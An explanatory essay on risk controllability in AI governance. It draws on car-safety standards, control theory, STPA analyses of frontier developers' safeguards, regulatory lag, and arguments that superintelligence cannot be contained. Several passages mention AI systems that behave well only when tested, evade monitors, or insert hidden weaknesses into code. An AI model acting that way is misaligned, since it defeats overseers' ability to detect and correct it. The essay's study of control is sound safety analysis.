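# Risk controllability in AI governance: what it requires, how it is measured, and whether thresholds should gate release and research

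## What is risk controllability, and why might good AI governance depend on it?

Risk controllability is an institution's ability to set a limit on a risk, tell when the risk is exceeding it, and act in time to bring the risk back under the limit. The term has no standard definition; this working one draws on older ideas from engineering and the study of technology. The institution may be a company that builds AI models, a regulator or a state. How well any of them can do this is a question of AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements through which people try to steer how AI is made and used. The hardest cases concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

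Risk controllability is the ability to set a plausibly attainable limit on a risk and reliably keep the risk within it. This is a narrower case of control as defined by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), who describe it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A schoolteacher or a political party can have this kind of control without any physical means of exercising it. Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reports that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length often never define control. It also distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. Controlling a risk differs from controlling a machine in a similar way. A company may be able to switch off its model at any moment and still not know that a customer is using it to break into a hospital's network. A regulator that has never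 touched the model may be able to limit the same risk, for instance by making the company check who its customers are.

### Risk before and after safeguards

Safety engineers define risk by the likelihood and severity of a harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out one such definition from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the same approach for frontier AI. They give less weight to the broader definition in ISO 31000, a general management standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes unexpected benefits.

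It helps to keep the two quantities separate. Few governments would treat a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths the same way as a hazard that reliably kills one person a year, even though the expected toll of each is one death a year.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are working, and it can be hard to judge from the quality of the safeguards. Suppose a model can give expert help with a dangerous pathogen, and a filter stops 99 of every 100 requests for such help. A single attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The residual risk therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the filter. Good safety practice does not aim for zero residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as eliminating risk or reducing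 it to an acceptable level.

The gravest risks from frontier models fall into a few kinds:

- Misuse: a person uses a model to carry out an attack, above all by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems.
- Loss of control: people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems do, or no longer steer the outcomes that matter to them.
- Automated AI research: models do much of the work of building better models, which could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

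In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes mandatory testing in these same areas, with biological and cyber misuse counted separately. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and cites its Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the cyber risk is already here. He thinks biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after.

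### Older ideas of controllability

Controllability has its most exact meaning in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some series of inputs can bring it to any chosen state in a finite time. In a linear system, the state x, a list of n numbers, changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, A describes how the system moves without input, and B describes how the input acts on it. Such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the inputs can push the state, directly or through the system's own motion, in n independent directions.

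Two water tanks on a single pipe fail this test if the pipe fills or drains both at the same rate. An operator can raise or lower the two levels together but can't change the difference between them. Here A is zero and B is the column (1, 1), so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. A stronger pump would not help, because it would still change both levels equally. Similarly, a regulator with the power to impose enormous fines on a developer has little control over a model that anyone can already download.

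The mathematical property guarantees only that suitable inputs exist. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them, and the basic test sets no limit on how large they may be. The property also presupposes equations for the system, which nobody has for a company or an economy. Much of what people want to control was never engineered, so Chin and colleagues set aside the engineering definitions.

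Car safety uses a looser concept of controllability that includes people. Under ISO 26262, controllability is the ability to avoid a specified harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", usually the driver. Engineers assign each hazardous event to one of four controllability classes.

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users usually able to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
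| C0 | Controllable in general | – |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The C2 figure comes from the standard's 2011 edition, as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, and the C3 figure comes from *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018). The 99% for C1 follows from the standard's rule that neighbouring classes differ by an order of magnitude, so if one driver in ten may fail in C2, one in a hundred may fail in C1. All of these figures are guidance and leave room for interpretation. Electronic Design points out that the wording for C2 does not specify which drivers count or how often "usually" is. C3, the worst class, is also wider than its name suggests, since it includes faults that 85% of drivers could handle.

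Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, write the scheme as R = F(f, C, S), where risk (R) is a function of how often the hazardous event occurs (f), how controllable it is (C) and how severe the harm would be (S). In practice, engineers use a table to assign a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a lower grade for which ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that could kill, in a situation that drivers meet often, gets level B if it is simply controllable, C if it is normally controllable and D if it falls in the worst controllability class. The standard therefore demands more rigour in preventing failures that people are less able to control.

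Automation disturbs this arrangement by removing the person. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, published an assessment of systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. The analysts rated the hazard of the system steering too little and the car leaving the road at level B when an attentive driver was in charge, and at level D when the driver was inattentive or the car drove itself. For the most automated cars, they assumed class C3 because some designs have no steering wheel.

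Even with a driver present, controllability is hard to measure. Ellims and Monkhouse injected faults into an electric car with motors in its wheels and estimated drivers' reaction times over 89 runs. The drivers mostly corrected course within half a second. Ellims and Monkhouse attribute this speed to reflex, because a sudden pull to one side feels like a gust of wind, which drivers have often experienced. People handle emergencies worse when they have never practised them, and braking reaction times in the research the pair cite range from 0.32 seconds to more than 4. A company or ministry facing an unfamiliar kind of AI incident is probably closer to a driver in an unpractised emergency.

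Some engineers have responded by widening the concept. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) treats controllability as the capability to manage risks in a hazardous scenario, whether by a human or the vehicle. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose measuring how reliably a driverless car can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in the time available. They compare the fallback capability claimed for the design with what tests can demonstrate in a given setting, such as a road with a blocked shoulder. If the evidence falls two or more classes short, the claim is invalid for that setting unless the makers change the design or restrict where the car may drive. It also makes sense to compare an institution's written emergency plan with what the institution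 can demonstrate in tests.

The analogy with cars has limits. ISO 26262 works hazard by hazard, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the standard does not explicitly require quantifying the net risk of the whole system. There are also statistics on road harm, such as the 80 deaths or serious injuries per billion miles that Ellims and Monkhouse cite for England in 2010, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

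In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma involving this lack of early evidence. A technology is easy to change early on, but people then know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The usual explanation for the delay, given in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that effects become visible only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build their economic and social lives around it.

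Amodei's account of AI policy follows the same pattern. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee biological weapons and dangerous autonomy, but not the form the risks would take or how best to test for them. The company concluded that detailed rules might miss the real dangers, so it backed laws requiring disclosure instead. By 2026 Amodei considered the risks clear enough for binding regulation, but feared that governments' first moves were at least a year behind the technology. This is a developer's account, and a critic could answer that the industry gained from the wait, but in either case the delay left regulation further behind the technology.

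Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers remember the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, making a technology less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and "enhancing controllability". For example, a society can change course more easily with many small units than with a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. How well people can control a technology therefore depends partly on how they build it.

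### The stages at which an institution can act

Developers face a smaller version of the dilemma each time they make a frontier model. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts a very large body of text and other data well. The developer can choose the size of the training run, remove dangerous material from the data, or stop the run. It can also test saved copies of the model during training, but the model's abilities are still forming, so the developer has limited knowledge of what it is making.

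Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model develops much of its skill at long tasks at this stage, along with some of its habits. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and if they find something alarming in testing, they can go back to an earlier copy of the model.

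Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. It can begin well before the public hears of the model. Some risks already exist: thieves could steal the weights, the model could take harmful actions inside the company's systems, and it could speed up the next round of AI research. The company can restrict who uses the model and what it can access, but a regulator whose powers begin at the point of sale cannot yet intervene.

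After external release, a developer's control over a model depends mostly on the form of release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off customers and withdraw the model, though withdrawal becomes expensive once businesses depend on it, whereas a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them. The stages also overlap, since developers keep training models and using them internally after release. Still, the general pattern is the one Collingridge described, in which developers learn things from real use that they did not learn from tests, at a time when changing course is harder.

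### Thresholds and gates

Much of the debate over these stages concerns two devices. One is the threshold, a level of some measured quantity, set in advance, at which a specified action is required. The quantity might be computing power, a model's capability, or the likelihood of a harm. The action can be less than a halt. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, but crossing the threshold would not in itself count against the model.

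A gate is a rule that prevents a step such as training or release until stated conditions are met. For example, Monkhouse explains in a 2022 doctoral thesis that carmakers following ISO 26262 can release a vehicle system for production once sign-off testing shows that the residual risk is acceptable with the safety mechanisms in place. Amodei wants something similar for frontier models, based on aviation. Testing and audits would be compulsory, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks.

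When there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a model's risks can be controlled, a gate holds the model back, whereas a system that relies on officials to step in and object lets it through.

### The precondition claim

Many proposals for thresholds and gates rest on the claim that people can pursue AI's benefits responsibly only if they can keep its worst risks within limits, because the benefits and the dangers come largely from the same abilities. Amodei expects AI to transform the development of medicines and also fears its use in making biological weapons, and both depend on models becoming very good at biology. An institution that can control the risk can decide how much of it to accept for the sake of the medicines, and can revise that decision if it turns out badly. Without that control, the institution takes on whatever risk the technology brings, and it cannot undo the decision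 if the harm is irreversible.

The claim is conditional, so it leaves open whether the risks of very capable AI can be controlled at all, which some researchers doubt, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable. It also applies only to the worst risks, since societies live with many lesser ones and correct them as they go. Amodei likens present models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers get the design wrong. He accepts that later systems may be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. A regulator can ground a faulty aeroplane after the first crash, but the ability to keep a risk like that of nuclear material within its limit would have to exist before the first failure.

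## What does an institution need in order to control a risk?

Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. An institution must be able to set and change goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever might push it off course, which is known as requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

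This account separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. For a regulator trying to limit AI-assisted cyberattacks, the system would include its inspectors, its legal powers and the developers it regulates, who have goals of their own. The function f(g, s) equals "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An institution is in control of a goal if f(g, s) equals "yes" for some system available to it. The answer can differ from goal to goal, so asking whether a regulator controls AI risk in general means little.

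The definition also excludes goals that would be met without any action, such as the sun rising tomorrow, and successes due to luck. A year without an AI catastrophe does not show that a country controlled the risk, because there might have been no catastrophe even if the country had done nothing.

### Setting and resetting goals

A deadlocked parliament cannot set goals, either in every area or in one area while it governs normally elsewhere. Other institutions set goals far beyond their reach, and their failed attempts use up the means they would need to achieve modest ones.

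Changing a goal matters as much as setting it, because most goals serve higher ones. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original route and flight. AI rules face a similar problem when they use the computing power used in training to decide which models need extra risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it runs, which may make such thresholds less effective. A regulator could then check every model above the threshold and still miss dangerous ones below it. If changing the threshold requires a new law, the regulator will keep meeting a goal that no longer serves its purpose.

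Goals can also change too easily. Chin and colleagues describe goal drift, in which worse goals gradually displace good ones, as when researchers start aiming for many publications instead of good work. A company that relaxes its risk limit whenever a new model approaches it has a similar problem.

### Sensing, deciding and intervening

In a control loop, an institution gathers information about the world, uses it to decide what to do, acts, and then starts again by checking what the action changed. To do this, it needs a good understanding of what it is trying to control. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies), made this point in 1970 with their "good regulator" theorem, which holds that a good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system.

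Sensing often fails because the data is biased. A bus company that plans its routes using data from its app will undercount elderly passengers, who are less likely to use the app, and may cut routes they need. An AI regulator that relies on voluntary incident reports could make the same mistake, since the developers with the best monitoring would probably report the most incidents and look the most dangerous.

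Good information can still lead to a bad decision or no decision at all. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. People under pressure may freeze when they have too many options, or stick to a decision after the facts have changed.

Interventions can come too late or in the wrong place. The right antibiotic does less good once an infection has spread. France's Maginot Line was a sophisticated defence, but in 1940 Germany went around it through Belgium. Similarly, a ban on releasing a dangerous model would not prevent harm from its internal deployment.

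Institutions also tend to intervene indirectly. A delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses that make timely delivery more likely, but leaves the driving to its drivers. A regulator acts on developers in much the same way, so its control loop works only if developers respond to its rules and penalties as it expects.

### Requisite variety

Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. In its simplest form, the law compares the number of kinds of incident with the number of possible responses. Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of incident and has 4 possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each kind of incident. At least one response must then serve 3 or more kinds of incident, so there will be at least 3 different outcomes. To be sure of the outcome it wants, the regulator would need at least 12 responses.

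Chin and colleagues extend the idea to strength, speed and reach. A heating system may be too weak for a blizzard, or too slow because its thermostat takes a reading only once a day. They also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (effective variety), and only effective variety counts towards control. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours. Similarly, a regulator may have the legal power to withdraw a model but have no staff on duty who are authorised to use it, or be unwilling to use it against a product that hospitals depend on.

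Volume can overwhelm a system that handles single cases well. An office that can answer one freedom-of-information request on time may fail when a thousand arrive together. Chin and colleagues think AI is already adding to this load. Courts need much more effort to check fake evidence than it takes to generate, and low-quality papers have overwhelmed scientific journals. Courts and journals can lose some control this way without any AI system gaining it.

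### Aligned goals

A large institution depends on people and organisations with their own goals. These goals can differ from the institution's but must be compatible with them where they affect its work. A delivery company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar, but not a wish to keep the parcels. Misalignment can also arise between colleagues, as when one manager cuts staff to save money while another hires to raise output, or between present and future needs, as when a hungry farmer eats the seed for next year's crop.

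Incentives help, but they usually reward a proxy that people can satisfy without serving the real goal. If a delivery company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Similarly, if a regulator judges AI developers by how many safety tests they complete, they may run many easy ones.

Rules that keep an institution's parts strictly aligned also limit what those parts can do. An AI company that requires three approvals before anyone can restrict a model will make fewer mistaken shutdowns but take longer when a shutdown is necessary. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between alignment and variety, and they do not think an institution can settle it permanently.

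The four conditions overlap, so one accident can involve failures of several. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The seal lacked the variety to cope with the cold, but engineers had warned about it, and managers under pressure to fly 24 missions a year launched anyway. A better seal would have withstood the cold but left the schedule pressure in place. The framework is therefore more useful for finding possible repairs than for assigning each failure a single cause.

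### Companies, governments and humanity

Chin and colleagues find that companies and governments often lose some control after choosing to adopt AI. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, resolving queries in under 2 minutes where staff had taken 11. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service on unusual cases got worse, and its chief executive later admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far. The company had taken the assistant's success with common cases as evidence that it would handle rare ones well. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and keeping a fallback for the skills they replace.

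Formal approval does not guarantee control either. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mocking the democracy movement. The company said a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people reviewed the promotion in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without approval. An AI developer could likewise collect every signature its release process requires and still fail to control the risk.

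Humanity has no central authority or designed control loop, but it can still act as though it did. When scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues think humanity has stayed resilient largely because its many institutions fail for unrelated reasons. They worry that AI is reducing this variety, and cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for businesses' access to language models in late 2025. A flaw shared by those models could appear in thousands of organisations at once. One remedy they suggest comes from banking, where regulators impose heavier requirements on the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

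They aim to make failures recoverable because they consider complete control impossible at any scale. That is sensible for chatbots and marketing campaigns, but less reassuring where a single failure could be permanent.

### Control in layers

Safety engineers have a more structured way of studying how institutions control one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats accidents as a problem of inadequate control. As *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains, earlier approaches concentrated on human error, broken components or safety culture. STAMP represents a whole organisation or industry as a stack of controllers. Each layer constrains the one below and needs feedback from it. Applied to AI, a simple version might look like this:

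| Controller | What it controls | How it constrains | What feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Regulator | Laws, powers, budget | Reports and hearings |
| Regulator | Company | Testing rules, orders, fines | Audits and incident reports |
| Company | Team | Policies, staffing, deadlines | Test results and staff concerns |
| Team | Model | Training, permissions, shutdown | Logs and monitoring |

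A break in either direction can cause problems several layers away. If a team does not tell its managers about a worrying test result, the regulator and the legislature will also be misinformed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that goes with the model. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They draw the control structure, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list four ways for a control action to be unsafe. For an order to withdraw a model, they would be:

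- The regulator does not give the order when it should.
- The regulator gives the order when it shouldn't, for instance cutting off a hospital that depends on a safe model.
- The order comes at the wrong time, such as after the harm.
- The order lasts for the wrong length of time, for instance ending before the developer has fixed the fault.

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden weaknesses into a company's software and so expose sensitive information. According to Barrett and colleagues, this showed that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

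Barrett and colleagues study a simple arrangement in which people control a working system that contains an AI. Some of the failures they describe come from the AI, such as a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, but many come from the controllers. AI may develop faster than regulation, leaving a company with no clear limits to enforce. Managers may refuse to take a system offline, even though they know they should, because the business depends on it. Governments may relax a rule after several years without an accident, even though the rule, or luck, was the reason there were none. The study does not analyse the higher layers of management and regulation in detail, and it leaves open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

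In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary frontier developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They based its safeguards on real companies' published safety frameworks, system reports and legal duties, then applied STPA and two related methods.

They first checked whether the published arrangements were complete. They found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out:

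- maintaining the policy on what the AI can access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them each quarter
- pausing or restricting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have the missing controllers without disclosing them. Even so, an outsider cannot confirm that anyone has the job of pausing the AI.

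A System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identified the possibility that a stop order arrives too late. Safety staff might see the problem and have the power to shut down the agent, but act too late because they have to wait for approval or because a warning is stuck in a queue. This can happen even when every component is working.

With the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they looked at how ordinary work can weaken good safeguards. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and delete alerts that have never caught anything, while the agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers. Because these changes all come from the same pressure for speed, the safeguards weaken together and stop backing one another up. A new model can weaken them more suddenly if the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers also tend to read the agent's explanation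 of its code before or alongside the code, which makes them more likely to confirm what the agent meant to do than to check what it did.

These hazards are plausible, but nobody has yet shown how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents describing how companies are supposed to operate, and they acknowledge that other analysts might draw the structure differently. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are working as well as they can, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades its monitors. The findings are most useful as a checklist for developers or auditors.

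### The capability-control gap

Many people describe the problem as a race between what AI can do and what institutions can handle. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the difference as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens.

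Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as notation and not as a measurement. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that no common scale exists on which to subtract one from the other. Suppose, for example, that an index of capability rises from 60 to 80 while an index of control rises from 50 to 65. The gap grows from 10 to 15. If someone then changes the units in a way that doubles every value on the control index, it rises from 100 to 130 and the gap goes from −40 to −50. Control now appears to be ahead and pulling further ahead, although only an arbitrary choice of units has changed.

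Even with a proper scale, the direction of the gap would not show whether control was adequate, because a widening gap can still leave a safe margin and a steady or narrowing one can be unsafe throughout. A single total could also hide a serious weakness, since better protection against cyberattacks does nothing to stop someone making a pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separate assessments for different kinds of failure.

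### A regulator that takes nine months

Timing is easier to compare than capability and control, because a regulator's response time and the pace of AI progress can both be measured in months. Suppose a regulator takes nine months to review a frontier model, while the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported roughly this pace in November 2026. Task length would double 9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 times during the review, which is an increase by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If the model under review could complete 10-hour tasks, the best models could complete tasks of about 57 hours by the time the regulator decided.

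The late decision would still have some value. If the regulator found the old model dangerous, its successors would probably be dangerous too, though people might already have spent nine months using the old one. A finding that the old model was safe, which a developer would most want to rely on, would be much weaker evidence about far more capable successors.

The missing condition is requisite variety, specifically in time. Chin and colleagues classify regulation that lags behind AI this way. The regulator may have accurate tests, sound decisions and ample powers, but it will still be too slow. Sienicki and Sienicki express this kind of lag as τ_capability < τ_response, meaning that important changes arrive faster than the institution can assess them and respond. If we use the doubling time as a rough stand-in for the interval between important changes, τ_capability here is 3.6 months and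 τ_response is 9 months. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a lag does not prove that safeguards have failed, since existing restrictions may already cover the new model, or the developer may wait.

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for what *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

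Hiring more reviewers might not make each review faster. Suppose a new frontier model appears every three months and the regulator has one review team, which takes nine months per model. Over three years, 12 models arrive and the team reviews 4, leaving a backlog of 8. Three teams could keep up, but each decision would still concern a nine-month-old model. To stay within one doubling, the regulator would have to finish each review within 3.6 months, perhaps by starting during training or running tests in parallel.

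An institution could also make some decisions in advance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act physically, proposes "trigger-based adjustment", with thresholds that officials can revise. In the example, the regulator might rule beforehand that any model able to do tasks of a certain length must run under stricter security. It would then only have to establish that a model had crossed that threshold, which should take less time than a full review. This works only if the regulator has foreseen the right danger and can measure it quickly.

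The remaining option is to require the developer to hold each model back until the regulator's review ends. That would restore control over release but would also delay whatever good the model could do. It would not restore control over internal deployment unless the rule covered that too.

### Is the definition too wide?

Chin and colleagues count missed trains, lost elections and epidemics as losses of control, so by their definition such scenarios are common and have existed for a long time. A critic could reply that a term covering both a missed train and the end of human self-government is too broad to be useful. Chin and colleagues also cite Lee's (2021) argument that people never had control and so cannot lose it, and Watson and Brezovec's (2025) view that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it.

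Chin and colleagues answer that control comes in degrees and that someone always holds it at some level. When the *Titanic* sank, for example, the captain lost control of the ship and of his own life, while some passengers lost their luggage but still reached America. They also think their disagreement with Watson and Brezovec is mostly about framing, because their definition of control already includes shaping the conditions in which others act.

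This is a fair defence of the concept, but "control has been lost" then means little unless we specify who lost control, over what, and whether they can regain it. Asking about a particular risk and a particular limit avoids most of the difficulty. For example, car makers can keep brake failures rare even though nobody has ever controlled the whole course of history.

The definition does support Lee's point in one respect. Until recently, no machine could take over major decisions, so people did not have to do anything to prevent it. By the rule that excludes the sunrise, humanity was therefore not in control of that outcome. Keeping such decisions in human hands would then be a new task, and the fact that people have kept them so far would be no evidence that they can manage it.

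Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems themselves. People might be able to control the outcomes they care about, such as keeping their food supply, courts and elections working, without being able to direct every AI. For some risks, this is clearly possible. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whether or not anyone controls the model that helped to design it.

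But every such defence has to meet the condition of requisite variety, so people can do without control of an AI system only while they have enough other ways to counter what it might do. Chin and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case in which AI produces more disturbances than any human system can handle. As a system approaches that point, fewer outside defences would be adequate, and the outcome would depend more on whether people could still correct or stop the system itself.

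## Can the risks of very capable AI be controlled at all?

Some researchers think people could never reliably correct or stop a system far more intelligent than themselves, however good their institutions were. Amodei, whose company is trying to build very capable systems, disagrees. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

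On this view, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei accepts that the risks will never be zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

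In a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this the "operational excellence" theory. He agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, and he asks for a better safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

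Amodei claims that the risk depends heavily on people's choices and that it can be made very small. The first claim does not imply the second. If careful work could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 40% to 10%, the risk would depend heavily on people's choices but would still be very large. To show that it can be very small, Amodei would need evidence about how well safeguards work on systems that nobody has built yet.

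### Yampolskiy's case for impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He points out that researchers work on the problem without any proof that it has a solution. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) focuses on what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence (an AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task) that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could control that system could also control simpler ones. But even if nobody can control it, people may be able to control less extreme systems, and Yampolskiy agrees that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

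One of his arguments is a dilemma about who should be in charge. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs a workout.

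Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety, because they may give dangerous orders if they keep control and no longer have control if they hand it over. But the car example also shows that there are options in between. A passenger who can overrule the car's choice of rest stop gives up very little. Dangerous orders are also a familiar problem, and an institution can limit the harm they do without taking control away from everyone.

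Yampolskiy also compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises of this argument. AI systems will keep learning, changing themselves and meeting malicious people. Guaranteeing their safety forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has ever done this with complex software, and an existential disaster would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

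This is a strong argument against a permanent guarantee, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But the total can stay low without perfect safety if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. If it began at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%.

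Yampolskiy himself writes, in a passage quoted in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* (Berlinski, 2023), that we can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts". He and Amodei therefore agree that safety work reduces the risk but will never bring it to zero. They disagree about how far it can fall, and about whether any remaining risk of extinction is tolerable. Yampolskiy thinks partial safety is meaningless when humanity's existence is at stake.

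Others doubt there is enough time to learn how to control very capable AI, but don't think control is impossible. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, believe that smarter-than-human AI would be an unprecedented catastrophe if developed this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has said that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing.

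### The undecidability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) presents the best-known mathematical argument that control is impossible. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

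To see why, suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to show that no program can always recognise harmful programs:

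1. Suppose a program called Harm could always work out, in a finite time, whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Harm could therefore reveal whether T stops, by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful.
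5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect containment system would block a superintelligence whenever its actions would harm people and let it act in all other cases. Such a system would need Harm, so it cannot exist either. This last step assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, that its inputs could be arbitrarily complex, and that it would have at least one way to harm people.

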